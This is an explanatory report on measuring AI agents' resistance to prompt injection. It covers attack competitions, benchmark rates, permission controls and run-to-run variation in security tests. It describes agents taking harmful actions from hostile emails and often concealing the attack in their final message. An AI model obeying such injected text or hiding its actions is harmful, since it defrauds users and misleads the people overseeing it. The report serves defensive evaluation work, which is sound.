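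Concealment matters because people tend to read only the final message. The maker of the expenses agent could show Maria every tool call, but she is using an agent to avoid that kind of work. Dziemian and colleagues also doubt that people can inspect long records effectively.

The requirement also means that the headline rates understate how often the agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took them in roughly 16% of attempts and hid the attack in its final message in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the attack in about 24% of such cases, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. A company has a better chance of stopping a fraudulent payment if the agent reports it, but the payment is still fraudulent, so a tester should publish the rate of harmful actions as well as the headline rate.

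#### Transfer between models

After the competition, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken weaker models almost never worked on more resistant ones, and none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

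One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. They also warn that participants could reuse attacks that had worked on other models, which may make attacks seem to transfer between models better than they do. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

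If the pattern holds, keeping an agent private gives a company less protection, because an attacker can develop an email against a strong model that anyone can use and then send it to the accounts address without ever testing it on the expenses agent. The pattern also limits what testers can learn from public lists of attacks. The organisers published 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed commercial models. This was a responsible choice, but an agent built on one of those commercial models would pass a test made from the public list.

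Dziemian and colleagues seem to go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single insertion of text. They reason that participants had more information than a real attacker would, but the participants were evidently not the most skilful attackers possible. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants.

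### How the leading models of autumn 2026 score

The most recent comparison of many models comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by a company that sells AI security services. PromptArmor inserts attacks based on ones its staff have found in real products into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. The success rates for some leading models are:

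| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |

The error margins are too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra against its neighbours in the table, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.7 is clearly real. A security vendor also has a commercial interest in attacks that succeed. Still, the results fit OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 33.3% on the same benchmark.

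GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a single figure is weak evidence of a model's resistance. OpenAI's own tests of attacks in content gave an average of 3.77%, about a ninth of PromptArmor's figure for the same model. The two figures could both be correct, since the tests used different attacks, tasks and ways of counting.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an even wider spread. Most of the figures below come from the report Anthropic published in September 2026 alongside a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. They exclude the company's extra checks for injected text.

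| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one try | Fixed list from public competitions | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 tries | Same list | 4.8% |
| Operating a screen | Automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 0.18% of attempts |
| Browsing | Written against an earlier Claude model | 2.09% of attempts |
| Coding | Automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 2.68% of attempts |
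| Coding | Stronger version of that attacker | 90.93% of attempts |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Based on attacks found in real products | 10.0% |

The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the attack success rate rose from under 3% to over 90%. Claude Opus 5 was more resistant than Claude Fable 5 against the first attacker but slightly less resistant against the second, so a company that had chosen between them on the first result would have had to reconsider.

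Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then used for the test, with 200 attempts at each, so the 90.93% doesn't predict what will happen to a company's coding agent. CAISI had avoided this overlap in 2025 by holding tasks back. Anthropic considers the conditions highly permissive and reasonably treats the result as a stress test, but it also plans to make this its main coding test.

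Claude Fable 5.1 did much better on the fixed list, where an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced all of the compromised responses. Anthropic's system screens requests for dangerous content, such as help with hacking, and passes flagged ones to the older model, which received about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

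The 56.87% is the relevant figure for a company that uses the agent, because its agent would get the same substitute model. The substitution, a safety measure against a different danger, made the agent easier to hijack. The zero is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the requests that stayed with Fable 5.1 weren't a random sample and Gray Swan trained at least the first version of the attacker against earlier Claude models. To find out how well Fable 5.1 resists a trained attacker, somebody would have to train one against it.

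Even comparisons on the same fixed list of attacks can be unfair. Anthropic notes that models used in the competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them. It leaves those models out and reports that Claude models resist the listed attacks much better than rivals do. The best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries. PromptArmor, however, ranks two newer Gemini models ahead of Claude. A buyer should probably treat the choice between the leading companies as unsettled and test the agent it intends to use.

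### What an average hides

An attack success rate counts each of the attacker's goals equally. In the January 2025 exercise, NIST reported separate results for five injection tasks: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, sending a stranger a login code, sending tailored phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting the user's largest files before demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for some tasks were far higher and for others far lower.

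The malicious program was the most worrying case because the attack often worked and could enable many others. File theft rarely succeeded, but NIST advises against ignoring it because the damage would be great. The harmless email matters mainly as a sign that the agent follows strangers' instructions. These results are for single attempts, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will succeed more often.

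To see how an average can mislead the expenses agent's owner, suppose a tester tries three goals a hundred times each, before the company has removed any permissions:

| Attacker's goal | Success rate | Loss if it succeeds | Average loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless reply | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Pay a false $2,000 invoice | 24% | $2,000 | $480 |
| Change a builder's bank details before a $60,000 payment | 3% | $60,000 | $1,800 |

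The average success rate is 39%. If the developers train the agent never to send unrequested replies, the average falls to 9%, but the company's expected financial loss stays the same. The rarest type of success accounts for most of that loss. Its rate is also the hardest to measure, because three successes in a hundred attempts could easily have been one or six.

The loss figures are rough guesses, and some harms, such as the disclosure of everyone's salary, have no sensible figure. A tester can still report the rate for each goal alongside a description of the worst result. In this example, the company would quickly see the risk to the bank details and could remove the agent's permission to change them without waiting for a more resistant model.

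## Can an agent's permissions be limited from outside the model, and how is the limit tested?

If the expenses agent has no permission to change bank details, the payment service rejects any request to change them, even when an attack has fooled the model into making it. But the agent needs permission to submit payments, and that permission covers payments to the wrong firm as well as the right one. A program outside the model can set a finer limit by checking each action before it happens. Researchers have published several designs for such programs, which differ in what they check and how much useful work they block.

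### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. The payment service would reject a request from the cleaning firm to change a builder's bank details, because the firm has no credential. But if the firm hides the request in an invoice and the expenses agent passes it on, the service receives it with a valid key. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes a control for agents that hand work to other agents, treats indirect prompt injection as a new form of this problem.

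In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes two checks that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools the agent can call, while per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its specific values, is acceptable for this user at this moment. Many harnesses also check that a call has the right format, but a criminal's account number would pass that check.

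### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for a fixed check that examines the values in a tool call before the tool runs and refuses the call if anything is wrong. All three toolkits limited which tools an agent could use, but none had such a check by default. LlamaIndex, for example, confirmed that the tool existed and then ran it with whatever values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit let developers restrict the list of actions and the API key's permissions, but within those limits it forwarded the amount and customer the model chose.

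He then sent LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a simulated merchant's income to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out. ScopeGate, his own control, refused the same call. It checks that the tool is on the company's list, that restricted values such as account numbers are on approved lists, and that the amount is under a ceiling. For actions that must not be repeated by accident, it also requires a trusted one-time key. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. The approved lists must come from the company and never from a model's output, because an email that corrupts the call could also corrupt a list the model produced.

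ScopeGate stopped all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a prepared set. The same set had earlier exposed a bug in the prototype, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number, because such a value never counts as greater than the ceiling. In a 40-round test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, and ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 harmless calls. Mellafe Zuvic was testing his own control, and he says the results don't prove that nobody can get past it.

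His audit covers only default settings. A company may have added its own checks, and Stripe's hosted service may run others that the public code doesn't show. He therefore reports no vulnerability in the toolkits and treats the missing check as the developer's job to add. In a companion test of 27 models, the cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the leading models. A company that picks a cheap model to process invoices therefore needs the check most.

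### Rules checked at every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the values in the call. The checker applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then receives an error message and can carry on with its task. A rule for the expenses agent might be:

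```
allow submit_payment
when amount <= 2000 and supplier in approved_suppliers
```

Writing rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. The model can propose changes during the run. For example, once the agent has found the purchase order for $640, the model might narrow the rule to the cleaning firm and that amount. A hostile email might also cause the model to add a rule that allows changes to bank details.

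Progent applies a policy change automatically only if it narrows the agent's permissions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies, so the wording of an email can't influence the result.

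On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These figures come from a deliberately unfavorable setting in which the system approved every expansion of the policy. When the first policy stayed unchanged throughout the run, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so the first policy provides most of the protection.

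Most of the attacks were standard ones, so, as in CAISI's exercise, the low success rates are weak evidence of how the defense would hold up against a determined attacker. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the model that updates the policy, which raised the success rate only slightly. A determined attacker is mainly a threat to that model, because no email can bypass a rule that excludes a tool.

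The rules themselves may be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo tasks in which the attacker only steers the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, arguing that a person couldn't spot the manipulation either. That is fair, but the expenses agent faces the same problem when an approved supplier bills the company $900 for work it never did.

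### Permissions on the resources behind the tools

An agent may be able to reach the payroll folder through a search tool, a file reader and a web browser. With a separate rule for each tool, a developer could easily forget one. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, instead attach the permission to the folder, whatever tool the agent uses. The rule for the expenses agent would be:

```
Drive::Folder(purchase orders), read
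```

Each application supplies a function that determines which permissions a call needs, and AC4A allows the call only if the agent holds all of them. For example, if an agent has access to purchase orders but not payroll, AC4A would refuse a request for a payroll file because the agent lacks the "Folder(payroll), read" permission. AC4A would also refuse a search of the whole drive, so the agent would have to search only the purchase orders. When the agent works in a browser, AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent has no permission to see.

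The evidence for AC4A comes from two case studies, one of a simple game and one of a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent could read June but could not read July or add an event. AC4A also withheld the credit card details until the user granted access. Sharma and Grossman report no attack success rate or task completion rate, so it is not yet known whether AC4A is safer than Progent or blocks more useful work.

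According to the AC4A paper, the most serious practical limitation is that someone must write and maintain the functions. If a calendar's function states that a call reads only January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A will let the agent see the extra weeks. AC4A also can't yet express a condition such as "under $200", so the payment service would still have to enforce the expenses agent's $2,000 limit. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent with permission to edit one event could later delete another on the same date.

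### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control examines what led the model to request an action, which Progent's checker and AC4A don't do. It labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data carries the restrictions of all of them. If Maria and the head of personnel may read the payroll file, and Maria and the finance team may read the purchase orders, only Maria may read a summary of both.

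*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called FIDES with two main policies. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same ideas to agents that run commands, explains that a system can require just one of the two for outgoing data. Maria could then have the agent send a purchase order to an outside accountant, as long as no untrusted text could have prompted the request.

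If applied simply, the first policy would disable most agents, because everything a model does after reading one outside email counts as untrusted. FIDES and an earlier system, CaMeL, avoid this by using two models, an idea from Willison. The harness stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the content and puts its answer in another variable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CaMeL the plan can't depend on what the tools return. In FIDES the planning model may open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what it can do for the rest of the run.

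For the expenses agent, the rule might be "submit a payment only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to pay". Taken literally, this would stop the agent from paying any invoice, because invoices come from outside. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy when the second model is limited to a narrow answer, such as yes or no, which is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions. For each open purchase order, the harness could then have the second model answer only whether the email contains an invoice for that order. If the supplier and amount came from the purchase order, a hostile email might trigger an early payment for a real order but could not redirect the money.

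In AgentDojo tests with the model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. Costa and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
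| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Banking is the closest of these to the expenses agent's work, and FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks. In 44% of all the banking tasks, the right next step depended on what the data contained, which information-flow control handles badly. A stronger model, o1, completed more tasks with FIDES, so the loss in completed tasks is probably smaller with current models.

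The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields attackers will choose. If it trusts the notes that suppliers type into payment records, for instance, the policies will not stop an attack hidden there.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, report a loss of up to 30% in task completion with CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent that gets no human help against an unprotected one that would, in practice, ask a person to approve its consequential actions. They propose reporting the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals. Labels reduce the need for approvals because a person has to approve only the actions that the policies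 can't clear. A basic version of information-flow control cut the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions, but one careless approval of a hostile email would allow every action it requests. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing information-flow control methods add too much running time to be practical where speed matters.

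### Fixed rules, a second model or a person

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and the text of an email can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add that such checks take little compute because they only compare and log. But a rule covers only the cases its writer anticipated, so limits on supplier and amount might still allow the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example.

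A second model that reviews each action might detect that the renewal commits the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends using review models to spot ambiguous cases and refer them to a person, but says they should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. A review model may read the same hostile email as the agent, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can target it in the same way. Its verdict can also depend on the order of the evidence.

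Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which the model only extracts facts and fixed rules make the decision. For example, the model might report that a payment starts a new contract, and a rule would send all new contracts to Maria. An attacker could still trick the model into reporting the wrong facts. So a reviewing model should probably be able to refuse or refer a payment, but never override a fixed limit.

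A person can judge whether a payment makes sense for the business, and can phone the supplier. In Shi and colleagues' tests, human review of the first policy and every expansion of it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero. But they assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject malicious addresses, so the result shows what ideal approval could achieve. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which makes careful review more realistic.

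People who receive many approval requests tend to approve them without reading. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and they also warn that attackers can deceive the approver. Approval may fail even when the person is paying attention. *AgentLens* confirmed such a weakness in Aider, a coding agent, which required the user to confirm before it fetched a web address but did not check whether the address led to an internal system. OpenAI advises showing approvers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the expenses agent, "Pay $640 to the cleaning firm for order 318, account ending 4471" would be much more useful than "Allow use of the payment service?"

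### What permission tests check

A permission test starts with actions that the control should refuse. *DelegateGuard* stresses that an evaluation must separate what the model proposes from what the control allows. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads a hostile file with instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may try to follow them, but the control has worked if the company's rules stop the change before it reaches production.

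Test programs can record the wrong result for an attack. AgentDojo counted some attacks on FIDES as successful even though the policies had blocked the tool. Shi and colleagues found a similar error in one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and corrected the results by hand. It would be safer to check whether the attack had its intended effect, such as moving money, especially when the people correcting the score also built the defence. Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks that changed only the wording of a message, so their count of zero successful attacks doesn't mean that attackers had no influence.

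Permission tests need legitimate actions too, and ScopeGate's ten harmless calls are too few to show that it wouldn't obstruct a real finance team.

The credential checks in OpenAI's guide cover whether authentication, scope, delegation, replay protection and revocation work as intended. Replay means sending a valid request again, for example to make the payment service pay the same invoice twice. After the company revokes a token, the receiving system should refuse it, and any other system that accepted tokens derived from it should refuse those too. Systems should also refuse an expired token, even in the middle of a task.

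OpenAI also wants companies to test combinations of actions, such as reading the payroll folder and sending mail, since each action may pass a rule that examines one call at a time. Information-flow control can catch this combination because the payroll data keeps its label, and an outside recipient isn't among the readers the label permits. But neither Progent's rules nor FIDES's labels add up amounts, so an agent could still stay below an approval threshold by splitting a payment into smaller ones. Another system, ideally the payment service, would have to keep a running total.

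### How AgentLens sets the bounds of an audit

The tests above check existing limits. An auditor also has to find where limits are missing, which is difficult in a program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. *AgentLens*, a system for auditing agents before use, works out the scope from the agent's code and settings.

It first maps the agent's components and the connections between them. It marks possible weaknesses, using public reports about similar software and a scan of the code, and adds the agent's existing safeguards to the map. It then traces routes from the points where outside content enters to sensitive operations, such as running a program or changing a file. The audit covers these routes. Marking weaknesses alone would give a misleading scope. The agent Goose had 303 marked components but only 12 routes, while Aider had 60 marked components and 19 routes.

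For each route, a model writes a test input and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns. The agent runs with its normal safeguards on. AgentLens reports a weakness only if the run produces a violation that the testers defined beforehand. Security experts then review the findings by hand.

AgentLens traced 70 routes in five widely used coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve now have entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Two of the twelve are clear failures of a permission limit, in which an agent could read or change files outside its assigned workspace. AgentLens also confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents. AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single prompts, found three there, and Agent Audit, which only reads the code, found none that were confirmed when the agent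 ran.

Some of the 44 may be less serious for a company than they appear. In the Aider case, the test conversation included a request to fetch the internal address, and the user then confirmed it. The test shows that a check is missing, but an attacker who controlled only a file would still need the user to cooperate.

AgentLens also found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw, with no false alarms. Without AgentLens, the model it uses, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two of them in each of three attempts, so the method adds a great deal to the model's own knowledge. But AgentLens missed a quarter of the known vulnerabilities, and nobody knows how many it missed in the five coding agents.

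## Why can the same security test give different results on the same agent?

The expenses agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so it may pay a hostile invoice on Monday and refer the same invoice to the finance team on Tuesday. A tester who added a defence on Monday evening would probably credit it for the change, even if it had no effect.

### Where the variation comes from

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score z(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is:

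```
p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)/T)
```

Suppose "pay" has a score of 2, "refer" has a score of 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "pay" 73% of the time, and at 0.5, 88% of the time. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which here is "pay".

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1000 when added from the left, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 1001 when the two small numbers are added first. A provider's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism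 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers changing server load the main reason models give different replies at a temperature of zero. Whether the expenses agent pays an invoice could therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Servers can keep the order of additions fixed, but this slows them down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company's method gave identical output over 1,000 runs but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%, a loss that another team later cut to about 34%. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a fixed order more than halved the throughput of a batch of eleven.

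The provider may also change the model without announcing it. A company requests a model by name, but the provider decides which version answers. To guard against this, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, recorded the model identity returned with each reply and aborted the experiment if it changed. This precaution catches only the changes that the provider reports.

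Websites and data can change between runs too, even if the tester fixes the model's random draws. An employee may edit a purchase order between two runs of the expenses agent, or the agent may pay the invoice in the first run and correctly refuse to pay it again in the second. A tester can avoid both problems by restoring the same copy of the mailbox, the drive and the payment records before each run.

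Details of the harness that look unimportant can change the results. Chen and colleagues made harmless changes to the wording of 150 short tool-calling tasks, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general reminder to use the tools. Each model got nearly the same share of tasks right after the changes, but some of the tasks it got right were different.

Even identical runs can get different results if the harness scores them by different rules. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) scored the same 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The first counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, which gave an attack success rate of 21.7%. The second also checked the values in the tool call, which gave 1.2%. The rates differ because the agents often needed the same tool for their legitimate work. Under the first rule,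 the expenses agent would fail the test whenever it paid a genuine invoice during an attack aimed at the payment tool. The test suite that Shaw audited had also delivered only 4 of its 43 attacks to the agent, but counted all 43.

### How one early difference grows

A model reads its own earlier text at every step, so a small difference near the start can affect everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, at a temperature of zero, that had to make the same change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but then one planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The run whose first tool call searched a single file made its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while the run that first searched a whole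 directory made a correct change.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, with ten runs per task on 500 tasks in each of twelve configurations. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten rounds, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference but didn't make the scores more stable.

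Short tasks give much more consistent results. When Chen and colleagues ran their 150 tasks ten times each at a temperature of zero, the result changed between runs for only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks, depending on the model. Longer tasks can vary more because a small chance of diverging at each step adds up. If two runs had a 2% chance of diverging at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they would still agree after 50 steps would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. Real agents differ widely in how soon their runs diverge. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that repeated runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks for a Llama model, but on only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

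Two runs can take different steps and still reach the same result. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes deciding in advance which properties of a result matter, and treating two results as equivalent if those properties match. Two runs of the expenses agent might count as equivalent if the agent made the same payments in both, even if it read the emails in a different order. A security tester would also want to compare a few other properties, such as which folders the agent opened.

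Testers need to choose the properties carefully. In 1,140 runs of six models, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied the values they passed to those tools. This variation had no significant effect on success in the tasks studied, but it could be serious for the expenses agent, because the amount and the supplier are both values in a tool call.

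The same attack can also succeed in one run and fail in another. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, restarted AgentDojo tests many times from the point where the agent first read the hostile text. For most of the models, two runs gave the same verdict in 90% to 99% of cases when the model acted without first writing out its reasoning, but in only 65% to 94% when it reasoned first. The overall attack success rate was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 points between runs. Running each test once can therefore give a fair estimate of the overall rate but a poor indication of whether a particular email would work. The number of runs needed depends on which of these the company wants to know.

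### Flaky tests in ordinary software

Programmers testing ordinary software often rerun a flaky test, one that passes on some runs and fails on others, and ignore the failure if the test then passes. This is reasonable if the program is sound and only the test is unreliable, but with an agent it can hide a real weakness. If a hostile email makes the expenses agent pay one time in ten, a rerun will usually pass even though the attack can still succeed.

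The cause of a failure is also harder to find. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that a failure may come from a genuine defect, random token sampling, the environment, or a mixture of these, and that current testing tools do little to help developers reproduce it. The paper describes property-based testing, in which testers check a condition that should hold in every run instead of looking for one exact output, as a useful foundation. For the expenses agent, "pay only registered suppliers" is such a condition, and it applies whatever order the agent takes its steps in.

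### An irrelevant seed that changed the verdicts

When several sources of variation act at once, it is hard to tell what each one does. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, removed as many as they could and then changed one irrelevant detail at a time, a method they call TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects). Using models that anyone can download, they ran seven agents on their own servers at a temperature of zero, with one request at a time.

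Most of their results come from Agent Security Bench, a public set of attack tests. The part they used has ten roles, such as financial analyst and medical adviser, each with two legitimate tools. Each test adds one of 40 attacker tools written for that role and plants an instruction in the tool's description, for a total of 400 cases. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the transcript contains a particular text, which the simulated attacker tool returns when the agent calls it.

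They first changed Python's hash seed. (The benchmark is written in Python, and this seed is separate from the one used to sample the model's tokens.) With the same seed on the same server, every agent produced the same 400 verdicts. For the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed altered 14.2% of the verdicts on average and 17.0% at most. For each of the other six agents, the average was between 2.3% and 9.5%.

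Most of these changes in verdict don't show up in the attack success rate, because changes from success to failure were largely offset by changes from failure to success. The rate varied by only 5.0 percentage points across five seeds for Llama-3.1-8B, and by less for the other agents. For Gemma-3-27B, it was 8.2% with each of two seeds, even though 7.0% of the verdicts differed between them.

The seed affects the verdicts because it changes the order in which the harness lists the tools for the agent. The harness puts the tool names into a Python "set", a collection with no fixed order, and then turns the set into a list. Python orders the set using numbers calculated from the names and a random seed. The benchmark doesn't fix the seed, so the position of the attacker's tool in the list varies randomly.

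Bounite and Iklassov checked this explanation against 20,770 comparisons, each between two runs of the same case under different seeds. In 5,439 comparisons the two seeds happened to give the same tool order, and the verdict never changed. It changed in 1,313 of the remaining comparisons, where the order differed.

Sorting the tool list alphabetically makes runs agree, but it can also greatly change how often attacks succeed. When Bounite and Iklassov switched from reverse alphabetical to alphabetical order, successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 118 to 193 out of 400, an increase of 18.8 percentage points. The rate rose by about 6.5 points for two other agents and changed by at most 2.5 points for the remaining four.

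Listing the tools in alphabetical order can make an agent look more vulnerable because it puts the attacker's tool first, and some models favour the first tool in a list. The benchmark capitalises the names of attacker tools, such as "DiagnosisManipulation", and writes legitimate ones in lower case, and computers normally sort capital letters before lower-case ones. The order can also determine which agent looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in reverse order, but in alphabetical order Llama-3.1-8B looked 12.6 points more vulnerable than Mistral-Nemo-12B.

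Which rate to use depends on whether an attacker can choose where its tool appears. If it can, the relevant figure for Llama-3.1-8B is the 48.2% from alphabetical order. If the position is random, an average over random orders is better, and Bounite and Iklassov put that at 38.1%.

### Did the defence work?

Bounite and Iklassov call details such as the hash seed "content-free state", because they carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defence. They measure the influence of a change from state n to state n′ as the share of cases whose verdict changes:

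```
I(n, n′) = cases with different verdicts under n and n′
           / cases measured under both
```

Now suppose that a tester compares an agent with and without a defence, and let Δ be the difference between the two attack success rates. Each changed verdict moves a success rate by one case. A change of state therefore can't move Δ by more than the influence on the undefended agent plus the influence on the defended one. TARE calls this sum the margin. It measures Δ under two states and attributes the effect to the defence only if Δ is larger than the margin both times, whether the defence lowers the rate or raises it:

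```
|Δ| > I(undefended) + I(defended)
```

The "sandwich" defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and by 1.8 points under another. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin for seed changes is (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points. An effect must exceed this margin to pass, and both reductions are far below it.

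The defence may still have an effect, because the margin assumes the worst case, in which every changed verdict counts against the defence. Alphabetical sorting came close to this on Llama-3.1-8B, where 84 of the 93 verdicts it changed moved in the same direction.

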